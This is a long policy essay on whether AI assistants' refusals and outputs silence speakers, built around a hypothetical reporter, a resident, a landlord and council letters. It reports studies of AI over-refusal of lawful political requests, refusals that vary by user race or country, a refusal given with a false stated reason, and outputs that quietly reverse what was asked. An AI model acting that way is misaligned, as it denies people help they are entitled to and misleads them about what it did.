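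Suppose assistants help another 300 residents write to the council about the bus depot, one letter each. The official still reads only 100 letters, so each original writer's chance of being read falls from one in three to one in six. That seems fair, because the newcomers previously had no chance and now have the same chance as everyone else. If a landlord instead adds 3,000 signed letters to the original 300, his will make up about 91 of the 100 the official reads, although he could have made his case in one.

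Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote the California bill, told Planning Magazine that the effort of commenting helps officials see what matters to the public, and that AI can reduce this effort to nothing. But the effort people put in also depends on their free time, education and fluency in English. A nurse on night shifts may care more about the flats than a retired solicitor who writes five pages. If officials want to know how strongly people feel, they need a better measure than effort.

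Cabaldon's bill became law on 30 September. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own dealings with an agency, provided the amount is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The legislature thus tried to distinguish the new writers from the landlord without setting a numerical limit.

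The receiving institution is usually better placed than an assistant to set that number. A council knows how many letters have arrived and how many its staff can read, and it can apply one limit to everybody, whatever software they use. An assistant helping one resident can't tell how many others have written. If it refused her to protect other people's share of attention, it would turn away someone with an equal claim to be heard. The landlord's request is different because the assistant can see from the start that he wants 3,000 letters. It could reasonably offer him one thorough letter instead, though he could still get the rest elsewhere if the council had no limit.

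A council could accept one comment per person, or use software to group similar comments and pick out unusual ones for an official to read. A limit per person would require some kind of identity check, which grouping would not. Two civil liberties groups opposed the California bill partly because officials might question people or wrongly treat them as machines. One of them, Oakland Privacy, noted that Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias. Asking only for a postcode would be less intrusive, as a planner quoted in Planning Magazine suggests, but the landlord's software could easily supply a postcode for each of its 3,000 letters.

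## Does an assistant's refusal silence the person who asked?

An AI assistant's refusal restricts speech far less than a government ban does. A ban on a pamphlet threatens to punish whoever prints it, while a user whose assistant declines to write the pamphlet can still write it himself without being punished. It will take him more time, and the pamphlet may be less polished. The difference between a refusal and a ban shrinks if he has no other assistant to turn to, if assistants help his opponents but not him, or if an official has pressed the company into refusing.

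Suppose an assistant declines to write the resident's sharp column about the small-town reporter. If a human ghostwriter had turned him down instead, few people would say she had silenced him, since she would only have declined to take part.

AI companies can claim freedom of expression too. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) criticises the companies' rules but acknowledges that human rights law doesn't bind private firms, which have the freedom to decide what content they provide. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court reasoned that social networks make expressive choices when they apply their rules about posts. The philosopher Étienne Brown, in *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026) on the American Philosophical Association's blog, thinks that training a chatbot to respond in certain ways is at least as expressive as choosing such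 rules. But he isn't sure the court was right, because expressive conduct normally has to convey a message that an audience would recognise, and users may not see a refusal as anyone speaking.

The American free speech group FIRE argues that the law protects chatbot output because the developer who designs the chatbot and the user who prompts it have rights, not because the machine does. This argument doesn't settle what should happen when the developer's choices block the user's choices.

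### When there is nobody else to ask

The comparison with a ghostwriter assumes that someone who is refused can hire another ghostwriter. More than a billion people now use AI, and a few companies supply most of the assistants. When one of them tightens a rule, millions of people may lose the same kind of help on the same day.

In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) argues that refusal is a form of power, not a neutral safeguard. Her example is Microsoft's Copilot, which refused to summarise a published report and a magazine article about the use of AI in the war on Gaza, citing blocked content. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all gave her summaries, so the refusal did her little harm. But she points out that some people may have access only to Copilot because of where they live or work.

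Her experience supports both sides. As long as companies refuse different requests, a user can try another assistant, and each company can fairly say that it has only declined to take part. That defence weakens if every assistant the user can use declines the same request, or if assistants take sides. In 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama found that chatbots would generally support one side of certain arguments but not the other. If that happened in the bus depot dispute, objectors could still write their own letters, but it would take them an evening, while the other side could use an assistant to do it in a minute.

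The consultant Caroline De Cock goes further in Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought*, arguing that refusals in private chats limit freedom of thought because people use chatbots much as they use a notebook. That seems too strong, since the resident can still think what he likes about the reporter after a refusal. But privacy does affect whether an output silences someone, since a column that only he reads can't drive her out.

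### What listeners lose

Brown asks whether people can lose their free speech when nobody stops them from saying anything. He imagines one law that bans chatbots unless they pass safety tests and another that bans them unless their developers can show political balance. Under either law, users could type whatever they wanted. They might still lose some freedom of expression, because Europeans and Americans both understand it to include a right to seek and receive information.

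Brown uses Rubén Marciel's account of that right, which bases it on two interests. Citizens need good information to advance their own political views, and they need other citizens to have it so that those citizens don't support harmful or unjust policies. Brown notes that the right can count for or against regulation. On a laissez-faire reading, both laws violate it by keeping information from people who want it. But if the right gives governments a duty to keep the public well informed, it might even require such laws.

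Brown is writing about governments, but listeners have the same interests no matter who frustrates them. A resident understands the dispute less well if an assistant won't explain the objectors' case, or if hostile messages drive the reporter off the story. The argument therefore gives assistants a strong reason to answer questions and summarise each camp's views, but hardly any reason to write 200 versions of the same insult, since these would tell nobody anything new.

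### The human-rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights sets three conditions for restricting speech:

- **Legality.** The rule is public and clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim.** It protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals.
- **Necessity.** It is the least intrusive way to achieve that aim, and in proportion to it.

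The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has applied this test to AI companies twice, treating a detailed public policy as equivalent to a law. In the first report, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama examined six chatbots' policies as of January 2024. They found the rules on hate speech and disinformation too vague, and the hate speech rules also disproportionate.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) extended the work to eight companies, using policies collected in May and June 2025. xAI had no rules on either subject. Of the other seven, only Mistral AI listed precisely whom its hate speech rule protected. None of the seven fully explained the aim of its restrictions or clearly exempted particular users, such as journalists, from its hate speech rule. Such an exemption could help the reporter when she pastes abuse into a chat for a summary. Anthropic, Google,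 Meta and OpenAI did better on necessity, but because of public statements on matters such as reducing refusals, not because of their policies.

The test is a better guide to how a company writes its rules than to what its assistant will do. Mistral AI failed the necessity questions and Anthropic passed them, yet when Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tried controversial prompts, Mistral's model answered 95% and Anthropic's answered 73%.

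A rule against silencing could easily meet the second condition, because other people's rights include the reporter's freedom of expression. Legality would be harder to meet, because the resident couldn't tell from a ban on "content that silences people" whether he could have his column. A ban on writing dozens of hostile messages to one person would make that clear. Helping him with one message would meet the necessity condition better than refusing to help at all.

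### When officials apply pressure

A company can't say that it chose not to take part if somebody else made the choice. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, sent OpenAI a letter threatening to investigate it after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* describes the letter as an attempt to turn protected political speech into grounds for a fraud investigation. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, the law professor Genevieve Lakier said that an official may have the power to enforce consumer law but can't use the threat of enforcement to change how a company's products rank the president.

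American lawyers use the term "jawboning" for government pressure on private companies to restrict speech. FIRE's legal director testified to the Senate about it (Creeley, 2025, *What I told the Senate Commerce Committee about 'jawboning'*). FIRE wants a law requiring federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about content moderation. A bill from June 2026 would also let people sue officials who coerce AI providers over lawful speech (McKinney, 2026, *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure*).

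Officials may also press companies to change answers rather than withhold them. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users could count as deception, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026). The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that this would let the commission judge which outputs were accurate enough. Users can't tell whether an official influenced an answer or a refusal, which is a good reason to support FIRE's disclosure rule whatever one thinks of the companies' policies.

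### How often do assistants refuse political requests?

An assistant over-refuses when it refuses a request that its own policy, properly applied, would allow. Most tests instead count refusals of lawful requests, some of which the company may have meant its assistant to refuse.

In 2025 Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave each of eight models 64 prompts on subjects such as transgender athletes, Taiwan's status and responsibility for the war in Ukraine. Twenty-four were requests for the arguments behind a view, and 40 were requests for a Facebook post promoting one. Their think tank had tested models from three of the same companies the year before, with fewer prompts.

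| Company (2025 model) | All prompts answered, 2024 | All prompts answered, 2025 | Facebook posts written, 2024 | Facebook posts written, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4) | 36% | 73% | 0% | 58% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 46% | 91% | 33% | 85% |
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | 71% | 80% | 56% | 68% |

All three models answered every request for arguments in 2025, so their remaining refusals were all of requests for posts that someone might publish. xAI's Grok 4 answered every prompt, while Alibaba's Qwen3 answered 53%. The researchers ran each prompt once, in English, so small differences mean little.

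Refusal rates in a separate 2026 test were lower still. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 refused 1% of political requests, Claude Opus 4.7 3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% and Grok 4.3 10%. Grok was the most permissive model in the other test and the least permissive in this one, which may reflect differences in the prompts as much as any change at xAI. Even so, the 2024 figures for leading American models are out of date.

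Smaller models can refuse more often, especially when the prompt describes the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested political prompts that came with a short biography of the person asking. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of them at first, Llama 4 Scout 7.8%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 5.4% and GPT-6 Luna 2.4%. For an older model, Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal rate varied by 17 percentage points depending on the user's stated race. That difference would be hard to defend as non-participation, because a ghostwriter who turned customers away by race would be discriminating.

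Whether an assistant refuses can also depend on which country the request is about. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent politics and varied only the cities and the word for the government. Four leading Chinese models refused 86% of the requests about China and 24% of those about a foreign democracy. One of them, Kimi, offered a framework for organising a petition in a Canadian city but wouldn't help with the same petition in China.

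The Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without asking for help to organise anyone. Three of the four reliably distinguished criticism from organising when Liu and colleagues had them classify the requests, so confusing the two categories doesn't explain their refusals.

American models almost never refused requests for plain criticism, but they refused 23% of requests about China and none about a foreign democracy. Since nearly all these refusals involved organising, the models must have refused about 45% of requests for help with lawful organising in China. A Chinese activist who turned to an American assistant after a Chinese one refused would often have been refused again.

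Counting refusals misses cases where a model appears to help but doesn't. A user who gets an open refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. In a chapter of the 2025 report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton describe asking models for social media posts on 19 issues. No model refused outright, but when asked for a post answering "no" to a question, the GPT and DeepSeek models wrote one answering "yes" 22% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models they tested gave evasive answers, such as pointing users to official channels, to 23% of political requests in Chinese and 2% in English.

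### Criticism of named people

Published tests have covered political topics more than satire or criticism of individuals. The closest evidence comes from *DeflectBench* (2026), which tested four models on requests for personal attacks and other fallacious arguments. Some models refused nearly every personal attack when the request was direct or mentioned politics. Refusals fell to almost zero when the request presented the user as wanting coaching, although the named target was the same. The coached answers usually labelled the fallacy, which makes them less useful to an attacker. The subject of the argument made little difference, so refusals seem to have depended mainly on how the user asked.

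Refusing a request because of its wording is a poor way to protect the reporter. A resident with a fair complaint may get nothing if he bluntly asks for an "attack" on her reporting, while a practised harasser will have learnt to ask nicely.

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, used a gentler test, asking models to repeat the text of Wikipedia pages on 421 social topics. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time and GPT-5 1.2%. GPT-4.1's refusals clustered on American politicians, including Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. But about 70% of its refusals cited the length of the text, so the cluster may partly reflect the length of these politicians' Wikipedia pages.

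GPT-5's refusal to repeat Wikipedia's page on the "Weinstein effect" is more troubling. The page lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault, and GPT-5 offered a neutral overview instead because the allegations "could be defamatory". Dai and colleagues doubt that Wikipedia text exposes OpenAI to much legal risk, and compare the refusal to "collateral censorship", in which an intermediary suppresses lawful speech to avoid liability. Many of the accusers had struggled to get anyone to listen. A rule that protects named people from damaging claims can help the accused and hide what those accusers said.

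### Dialects and slurs

A filter that reacts to particular words will make more mistakes with people who use those words differently. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises earlier research in which harmful-content detectors disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English. It also reports that some filters removed such text from training data, and that some reward models, which steer a model's training, tended to score it lower.

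Assistants may also replace a user's dialect without refusing the request. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the start of a real tweet in that dialect and a choice of endings. Five preferred the ending in standard American English. If a resident asks for help with a letter to the council and the assistant replaces her way of speaking, the letter may no longer sound like her.

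There are few good current figures on how assistants treat reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of a group use about themselves, but a related task shows how a filter could go wrong. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful text without the hate. Refusal rates ranged from about 3% to 33%. They were highest on a dataset full of words for social groups, perhaps because the models treated the words themselves as a sign of harm. Most of the models were older, and newer ones may do better. An assistant could also wrongly refuse the reporter's request for a summary of the abuse she has received.

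### Twenty-two refusals for each abusive request stopped

Even an accurate filter can refuse far more legitimate requests than abusive ones, because abuse is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests about a named person is harassment, and a filter catches 90% of it while wrongly refusing 2% of everything else. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are abusive, and the filter stops 900 of them. It also refuses 19,980 of the 999,000 legitimate requests, or about 22 for each abusive one it stops.

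The figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare designs. Each row of the table is for a million requests and a filter that catches 90% of the abuse.

| Share of requests that are abusive | Legitimate requests wrongly refused | Abusive requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Legitimate refusals per abusive request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 900 | 19,980 | 22 |
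| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 900 | 1,998 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 9,000 | 19,800 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 5 | 2% | 180,000 | 16,000 | 0.09 |

The company can improve the ratio by making a better filter, or by applying the same filter only where abuse is common. The last row might describe requests for 50 or more messages to one person. Among those requests, the filter stops about 11 abusive ones for each legitimate one it refuses. But a filter applied only to those requests would miss a request for a single vicious message.

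A filter may still be justified at a ratio of 22 to 1, because harassment may drive a reporter off her beat, while a wrongful refusal may take only ten minutes of a resident's time. But some of the 900 harassers will get their messages from another tool, so the filter prevents less harm than it seems to. The wrongful refusals may also fall repeatedly on the same people, such as dialect speakers and people who write about abuse.

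### Who would a rule against silencing protect?

Much criticism of powerful people is meant to remove them from power. A resident who asks for a column calling on the mayor to resign wants him out of office, and perhaps out of public life. An assistant that refused to write anything that might drive someone from public life would protect the mayor from ordinary democratic opposition. The mayor would also be better placed to complain, because he has a press office and the resident doesn't.

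Mchangama describes how quickly a company may respond to such a complaint. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that Google's Gemma model had generated false and defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. When a Google executive explained that models sometimes generate false information, she told him to "shut it down". The next day, Google disabled consumer access to Gemma. Her grievance was real, because the stories were false, but correcting them doesn't normally require taking the tool away from everyone else.

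Narrow triggers for refusal would reduce this risk. An assistant can check whether a request involves a threat, a forged recording or dozens of messages to one person without judging how important the target is or how much the criticism might hurt. It would still refuse to fake a confession by the mayor while helping someone write a harsh column about the mayor.

Partial help can reduce the harm from a mistake. If the resident wants the column to accuse the reporter of taking bribes but offers no evidence, the assistant could write the rest and leave out the accusation. It could also write one message for someone who asked for 200. It should tell the person what it left out, since otherwise it would be supplying something other than what they asked for, which is the behavior Greene and Shapiro found.

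A stated reason helps only if it is accurate and doesn't insult the user. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) studied responses to requests in categories such as violent crime, and found that 70% of the reasons given for not complying were ethical, while 23% of the refusals came with no reason. A moral rebuke may suit someone planning a crime, but a resident with a fair complaint might take it to mean that decent people don't criticise reporters, and drop the column. The assistant would do better to tell him that it won't write more than a few messages to one person.

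The reason an assistant gives for refusing also has to be the real one. When Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, it replied that the page was too long, although it had repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

Several companies let users appeal account suspensions, as Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues note. An appeal against a single refusal would often be decided too late, for example if the council's consultation closes on Friday. The resident could usually rephrase his request or try another assistant sooner. But by checking a sample of appeals, along with refusals that nobody appealed, the company could estimate how many legitimate requests its filter blocks and whether critics of the powerful are among the people refused most often.

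## What would each view have an assistant do?

To act on any of these arguments, a company has to turn it into instructions an assistant can follow during a conversation. The four policies below range from ignoring silencing to treating some of it as a grave wrong. All four count direct harm against an output, though the weighing policy lets other reasons outweigh it.

1. The direct-harm policy. The assistant refuses an output if the output, or its immediate use, would probably injure an identifiable person. Injury includes distress, loss of privacy and the damage a false accusation does. It excludes whatever a person suffers from fair criticism or accurate reporting. Whether anyone stops speaking makes no difference.
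2. The short-list policy. The assistant also refuses four kinds of conduct, whoever asks and whatever their opinions. It won't write more than ten messages on one subject from one sender to the same person or public body. It won't fake a real person's words, voice or image in a way that could fool people. It won't invent authors or hide that several messages share one. It won't report someone for things the user has made up.
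3. The weighing policy. In every case, the assistant estimates how much an output would reduce other people's ability to speak, and adds any direct harm. It compares the total with the output's value to the user and the audience, and refuses some or all of the request if the harm is greater.
4. The protected-group policy. The assistant refuses outputs that do direct harm. It also refuses any output likely to disable or discredit a member of a disadvantaged group as a speaker, however useful the output may be. Discrediting her means leading people to disbelieve her unfairly. If the assistant can't tell whether an attack is fair, it refuses. The company decides which groups count.

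The limit of ten messages is arbitrary, but users can know it in advance.

### Whose premises support which policy

Ronald Dworkin denied that anyone has a right to a sympathetic hearing, which supports the direct-harm policy. Scanlon's early view that people should decide for themselves what to believe also supports it, although he would have excluded some of the harm that counts under the policy.

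Mill's distinction between a newspaper article and a speech to a mob and Fiss's comparison with a chairman who enforces rules of order both support the short-list policy. Strossen's fear of official discretion is a reason to keep the list short and specific. Hornsby and Langton could also accept the policy, since a forgery can stop hearers from recognising what a speaker is doing.

The weighing policy fits Langton's description of heckling as a conflict within liberty, because such a conflict requires someone to judge whose liberty matters more. It also fits Maitra, who values speech for its benefits, and Finlayson, who cares more about what a speaker loses than about which of Austin's terms describes the loss. MacKinnon's concern with the powerful silencing the powerless leads towards the protected-group policy. Fricker and Dotson explain why some groups are disbelieved more than others,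 though both write mainly about how audiences listen.

These writers didn't say what AI assistants should do. Most of the liberals were arguing about governments. Dworkin, for example, could oppose a law against discrediting women without objecting to a company that declined to help discredit them. Langton lists algorithms among damaging speakers but proposes no rule for them.

The companies' documents mix these approaches. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI let no one override its rule against demeaning people for their race, religion or gender. But a user could override the default against abusing an individual by explicitly asking for abuse, as long as no other rule forbade it. The rule against demeaning people differs from the protected-group policy because it also protects majorities. In OpenAI's examples, the assistant refuses to put "no white people" in an advertisement for a flatmate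 but agrees to write "no parents".

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants its model to have, comes closest to the weighing policy. It tells Claude to consider how likely, severe, reversible and widespread a harm would be, and lists political freedom and the protection of vulnerable groups among the values at stake, without ranking them. It also counts suppressing journalists and undermining citizens' ability to "communicate freely" as illegitimate uses of power. That is close to a general objection to silencing, but the passage is about concentrated power, so it may not apply to a resident with a grudge against a reporter, who has very little power.

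### The reporter's case under four policies

The table covers the seven original requests about the small-town reporter and two that came up later. It assumes that the company counts women as a disadvantaged group and that the assistant knows only what the user has told it.

| Request | Direct harm | Short list | Weighing | Protected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sharp column about her work | Write | Write | Write | Write only the charges he can support |
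| 200 hostile messages telling her to quit | Refuse | Refuse, offer one civil message | Refuse, offer one civil message | Refuse, because of the distress |
| A sexualised image of her | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| A fake recording of her seeking a bribe | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Abuse reports with invented details | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Thousands of comments from invented townspeople | Write | Refuse | Refuse, offer one in his own name | Write |
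| Her own reply and a summary of the abuse | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| A landlord's 3,000 signed letters | Write | Refuse, offer one | Probably offer one | Write |
| Fifty comic denials in her style, labelled as parody | Write | Write | Write a few | Refuse |

The policies agree on five of the nine requests, but they agree on the 200 messages only because of the hostility in them. If the messages were all polite, the direct-harm policy might allow them, and the protected-group policy would, because a polite suggestion that she quit doesn't make anyone misunderstand or disbelieve her. Only the short-list and weighing policies would still protect her.

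The same gap explains why an assistant under the protected-group policy, the strictest about criticism, would write the campaigner's comments. A flood of them would bury everyone's letters without discrediting anyone in particular. A real company would probably still refuse the campaigner because it also has rules against deception, but those rules wouldn't stop the landlord, who deceives no one. Under the short-list policy, a numerical limit would stop him. Under the weighing policy, the answer depends on facts the assistant may not know, such as whether the council groups similar letters before anyone reads them.

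The column is the hardest case for the protected-group policy. The resident thinks the reporter quotes the developer too often, but under this policy he would have to count the quotations before the assistant included that charge. If her male colleague covered the story in the same way, the assistant would write the column without a count. A defender of the policy would say that the same criticism harms her more because readers already give women less credit. That may be true on average, but the assistant cannot tell whether it is true of this reporter and these readers.

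The short-list policy doesn't handle the fifty parodies well, because labels address deception and the danger here is that readers will stop taking any denial from the journalist seriously. Writing only a few would keep the joke and reduce that danger. But an assistant that limits jokes about a journalist might well limit jokes about the mayor too.

### A true story meant to end a career

Suppose a clerk in the planning department has emails showing that the head of planning accepted a free holiday from the developer shortly before he recommended the flats. She asks an assistant to help her write this up as harshly as the evidence allows, and says she wants him never to work in public life again.

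If she succeeds, he will lose his job, his reputation and most of his influence on public debate. Without an exception for accurate reporting, the direct-harm policy would forbid the article. Under the short-list policy, the assistant would help, because she has faked nothing and wants only one article. Under the weighing policy, the assistant would count his loss but should give more weight to the public's interest in honest planning decisions. It might decide differently if the target were a baker and the emails described a drunken evening twenty years ago.

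If the official belongs to an ethnic minority, the protected-group policy would require an assistant to refuse, because it can't authenticate the emails. A rule designed to help people who struggle to be heard would protect a senior official from a junior employee. The company could make an exception for anyone who supplies documents, but those could also be forged.

The clerk's stated aim shouldn't count against her. Anthropic says Claude should help a user who asks how to whittle a knife, but not one who wants to whittle a knife to kill his sister. The clerk also says she means to do someone serious harm, but exposing corruption is a legitimate way to end an official's career, while there is no legitimate way to kill one's sister. Her aim would count against her if she planned to pursue it with threats or lies.

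An assistant could be most useful to her as a careful editor. It could match each claim to an email, mark what she has inferred, suggest asking the official for his side, and cut the paragraph about his daughter's illness.

### A campaign to get an opponent banned

A Traveller activist lives in the same town. A man with a popular local page posts almost daily that Travellers are thieves and that the council shouldn't believe a word they say. Some of his posts break the social network's rules, while others are merely hostile. She wants the network to ban him, so she asks an assistant for sixty differently worded complaints that her supporters can send to it.

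Under the direct-harm policy, the assistant would write the complaints if they were accurate. Under the short-list policy, it would refuse, because the varied wording hides that they share an author. It would instead help her write one precise report for each post that breaks the rules, and a notice asking supporters to report only posts they have read themselves. That might be enough if the network checks its reports properly. If the network acts only when complaints pile up, the refusal would make it harder for her to get a response.

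The weighing policy gives no clear answer. The man's posts discredit Travellers, and her campaign would remove him, so the assistant would have to guess who would lose more.

Under the protected-group policy, the assistant would help her, since her complaints don't disable or discredit a member of a disadvantaged group. If he asked for sixty complaints calling her a liar, it would refuse. MacKinnon would defend treating them differently, because equal rules for unequal people can preserve the stronger side's advantage. This is a serious argument when someone has established which side is stronger, but an assistant usually hasn't, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically can't verify what people say about themselves. The man might describe himself as the victim, or he might be disabled and belong to a protected group too.

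Governments also use this method. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports listed dozens of tactics, including filing abusive complaints against dissidents' accounts. If an assistant wrote mass complaints for users who seemed sympathetic, an operator like this could get them by making up a sympathetic story.

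### What an assistant can observe

A request often contains useful evidence, such as whether it concerns a named person, how many messages the user wants, and whether they should be in different voices or under invented names. The assistant may be able to tell that the target is a mayor rather than a private citizen, but it will know much less about who holds power in a small town.

Users sometimes reveal their aim, but those who mean harm can leave it out. In its October 2025 text, OpenAI told its models never to ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse. That seems sensible, since a practised harasser would lie and a resident with a fair complaint might feel accused. The models were still supposed to refuse anyone who volunteered an illicit purpose.

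Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and pick the response that would be best for all of them. Most people who ask for a critical column about a reporter probably want readers to agree with them. There are probably few good reasons to want 200 messages in different voices telling her to quit. The assistant can therefore refuse to write the messages without deciding that this resident is malicious.

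It also matters whether the assistant is writing text or acting through accounts. Anthropic generally considers direct harm worse than harm that someone else freely does with Claude's help, just as a locksmith who breaks into a house does worse than one who teaches a class that a burglar attends. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do, which would cover an agent that attacked a volunteer on its own initiative. An assistant that drafts a complaint leaves the user to decide whether to send it, while one that posts the complaint through twelve accounts does the damage itself, knowing that they all belong to one person.

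OpenAI instructed such agents to keep to a scope agreed with the user and to choose methods that cause little disruption to other people. An agent allowed to "deal with" the reporter's article should therefore not treat that as permission to contact her employer.

### What one conversation leaves out

The resident could ask for his 200 messages one at a time over a month, each in a new chat, or 200 residents could each ask for one. The reporter would receive much the same messages either way, but only the first case is one man's campaign. An assistant handling a single request couldn't tell the two cases apart. OpenAI writes in its account of the Model Spec that the assistant has to rely on the current interaction and "rarely knows" the user's intent or what happens to the text afterwards.

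In real campaigns, each piece of content can look innocent. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming data centres for higher household electricity bills. Many Americans hold that opinion, and an assistant that refused to express it would be taking sides in a real debate. OpenAI objected to the covert operation behind the comments. In a case from February, a group with links to the Russian network Rybar generated batches of short comments that then appeared under accounts seemingly from different parts of the world. A user who requests such a batch may not mention the accounts.

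The Chinese law enforcement case also shows how little a refusal may achieve. According to OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, the user asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, after she criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Editing a report looks like ordinary office work on its own, but OpenAI could understand the request by looking at the account's history. Even so, much of what OpenAI knows about the operation comes from the user's own description.

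Effects are even harder to predict from text. OpenAI found that some posts in a batch got tens of thousands of views while others got almost none, and that the popularity of the accounts posting them seemed to matter more than the use of AI. An assistant that tried to estimate how many people a message would silence would be missing the most important fact, which is how popular the account posting it will be.

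The table shows who is in a position to notice each sign.

| Sign | Assistant in one conversation | AI company watching accounts | Social network or council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many messages to one person | Only if the user asks for them together | If its own users request them, even separately | Yes, whatever software wrote them |
| Invented authors | If the user asks for them | Sometimes, from repeated requests | Sometimes, from registrations and posting times |
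| False abuse reports | If the user asks for invented details | Sometimes, from many similar reports | Often, by checking the posts in question |
| A target who has gone quiet | No | No | Sometimes, from a drop in her posts |

OpenAI left abuses such as spam mainly to its wider systems because these abuses depend on how people use a text after the model writes it. Its investigators look for patterns of behaviour instead of "isolated model interactions", according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic forbids customers from spreading malicious activity across several accounts to avoid detection, a rule that would be hard to enforce by checking one chat at a time.

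Account monitoring intrudes on users' privacy. To catch a man who asks for one message a day, the company has to connect his private conversations and work out that they concern the same woman. People who know this may be less willing to write frankly about anyone. A company could limit the intrusion by counting requests for messages to a named person, ignoring the opinions in those messages, and having an employee look at an account before suspending it.

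Other organisations are better placed to make some checks. The AI company can't tell whether a resident used a rival's assistant for the other 150 messages, but the reporter's email provider can slow down a sudden burst of mail, whoever wrote it. The council can limit each person to one comment, and a social network can examine a post before acting on 500 complaints about it. The assistant can leave these checks to them, and Anthropic similarly tells Claude that it isn't the last line of defence against misuse.

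### The mistake each policy would probably make

An assistant following the direct-harm policy would most often fail by helping with a campaign that has no obvious victim. Reviewers applying the policy would see thousands of individually harmless comments and approve them all.

An assistant under the short-list policy would tend to misjudge a request's purpose because it relies on the request's form. If the secretary of a tenants' association asked for thirty letters to the council, one for each tenant who had asked her for help, the assistant would refuse because the letters hide a common author. If it believed her and made an exception, the campaigner could get one too by telling the same story about his townspeople. A harasser who had learnt the limit could also avoid it by asking for ten messages today and ten tomorrow. To refuse fewer requests like the secretary's, the company could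 let the assistant write a template for tenants to complete in their own words. It could also make the limit harder to avoid by counting messages across conversations.

The weighing policy is most likely to fail by being inconsistent. Two residents might make the same request about the reporter, and only the one with the more moving story would get the column he asked for. OpenAI argues that specific rules reduce such variation between similar prompts and let outsiders tell whether a response is a mistake. Anthropic prefers judgement for most cases, but it also exempts its few absolute prohibitions from weighing, partly for predictability.

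A slight bias in those judgements could also add up. OpenAI warned models in its October 2025 text that avoiding or censoring topics could, over many conversations, exclude certain opinions from public debate. An assistant that consistently found environmental objectors a little more sympathetic than landlords could do the same to landlords' views without ever refusing to discuss housing.

The protected-group policy would most often go wrong by blocking fair criticism of people who belong to a disadvantaged group but hold real power. It might protect a woman who runs a large property company more than the male tenant she is evicting. An AI company could narrow the policy to attacks that rely on a stereotype, such as a column claiming that women can't understand planning law. The narrower policy would resemble an ordinary rule against hateful content and would no longer catch the fifty parodies.

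### Helping the target keep speaking

The reporter's own request matters too, because an assistant that refused every request to attack her would still have done nothing about the messages already in her inbox. A company could give its assistant a duty to help people in her position. Even if they disagree about what to forbid, liberals can support such a duty as more speech, and silencing theorists can support it because it helps a speaker reach her audience.

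The assistant should first help her document the abuse. It could sort the messages by date and sender, pick out threats, note repeated phrases that suggest a common source, and prepare a summary for her editor or the police. It should keep the original wording beside the summary, because toned-down threats are poor evidence. She could then read only the summary.

OpenAI already had most of the necessary rule in October 2025. It told its models to carry out limited requests to translate, summarise or classify material supplied by a user, even if they would normally refuse to produce that material, because the user already has it. This would cover abuse that a user pastes in. It wouldn't allow the model to add new abuse, so a harasser couldn't use it to generate more insults.

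How the assistant can help her reply depends on what has gone wrong. If people believe the fake recording, it can help her set out where she was that day and ask for the original file. If they mistake her denial for another parody, it can suggest publishing the denial in the newspaper under her name. If the network has suspended her, it can draft an appeal that answers each accusation. It should also point out that a public reply may bring the recording to people who haven't heard it, and leave the choice to her. The counterspeech trials didn't measure whether targets returned to public discussion, so a company should ask the people it has helped whether they returned.

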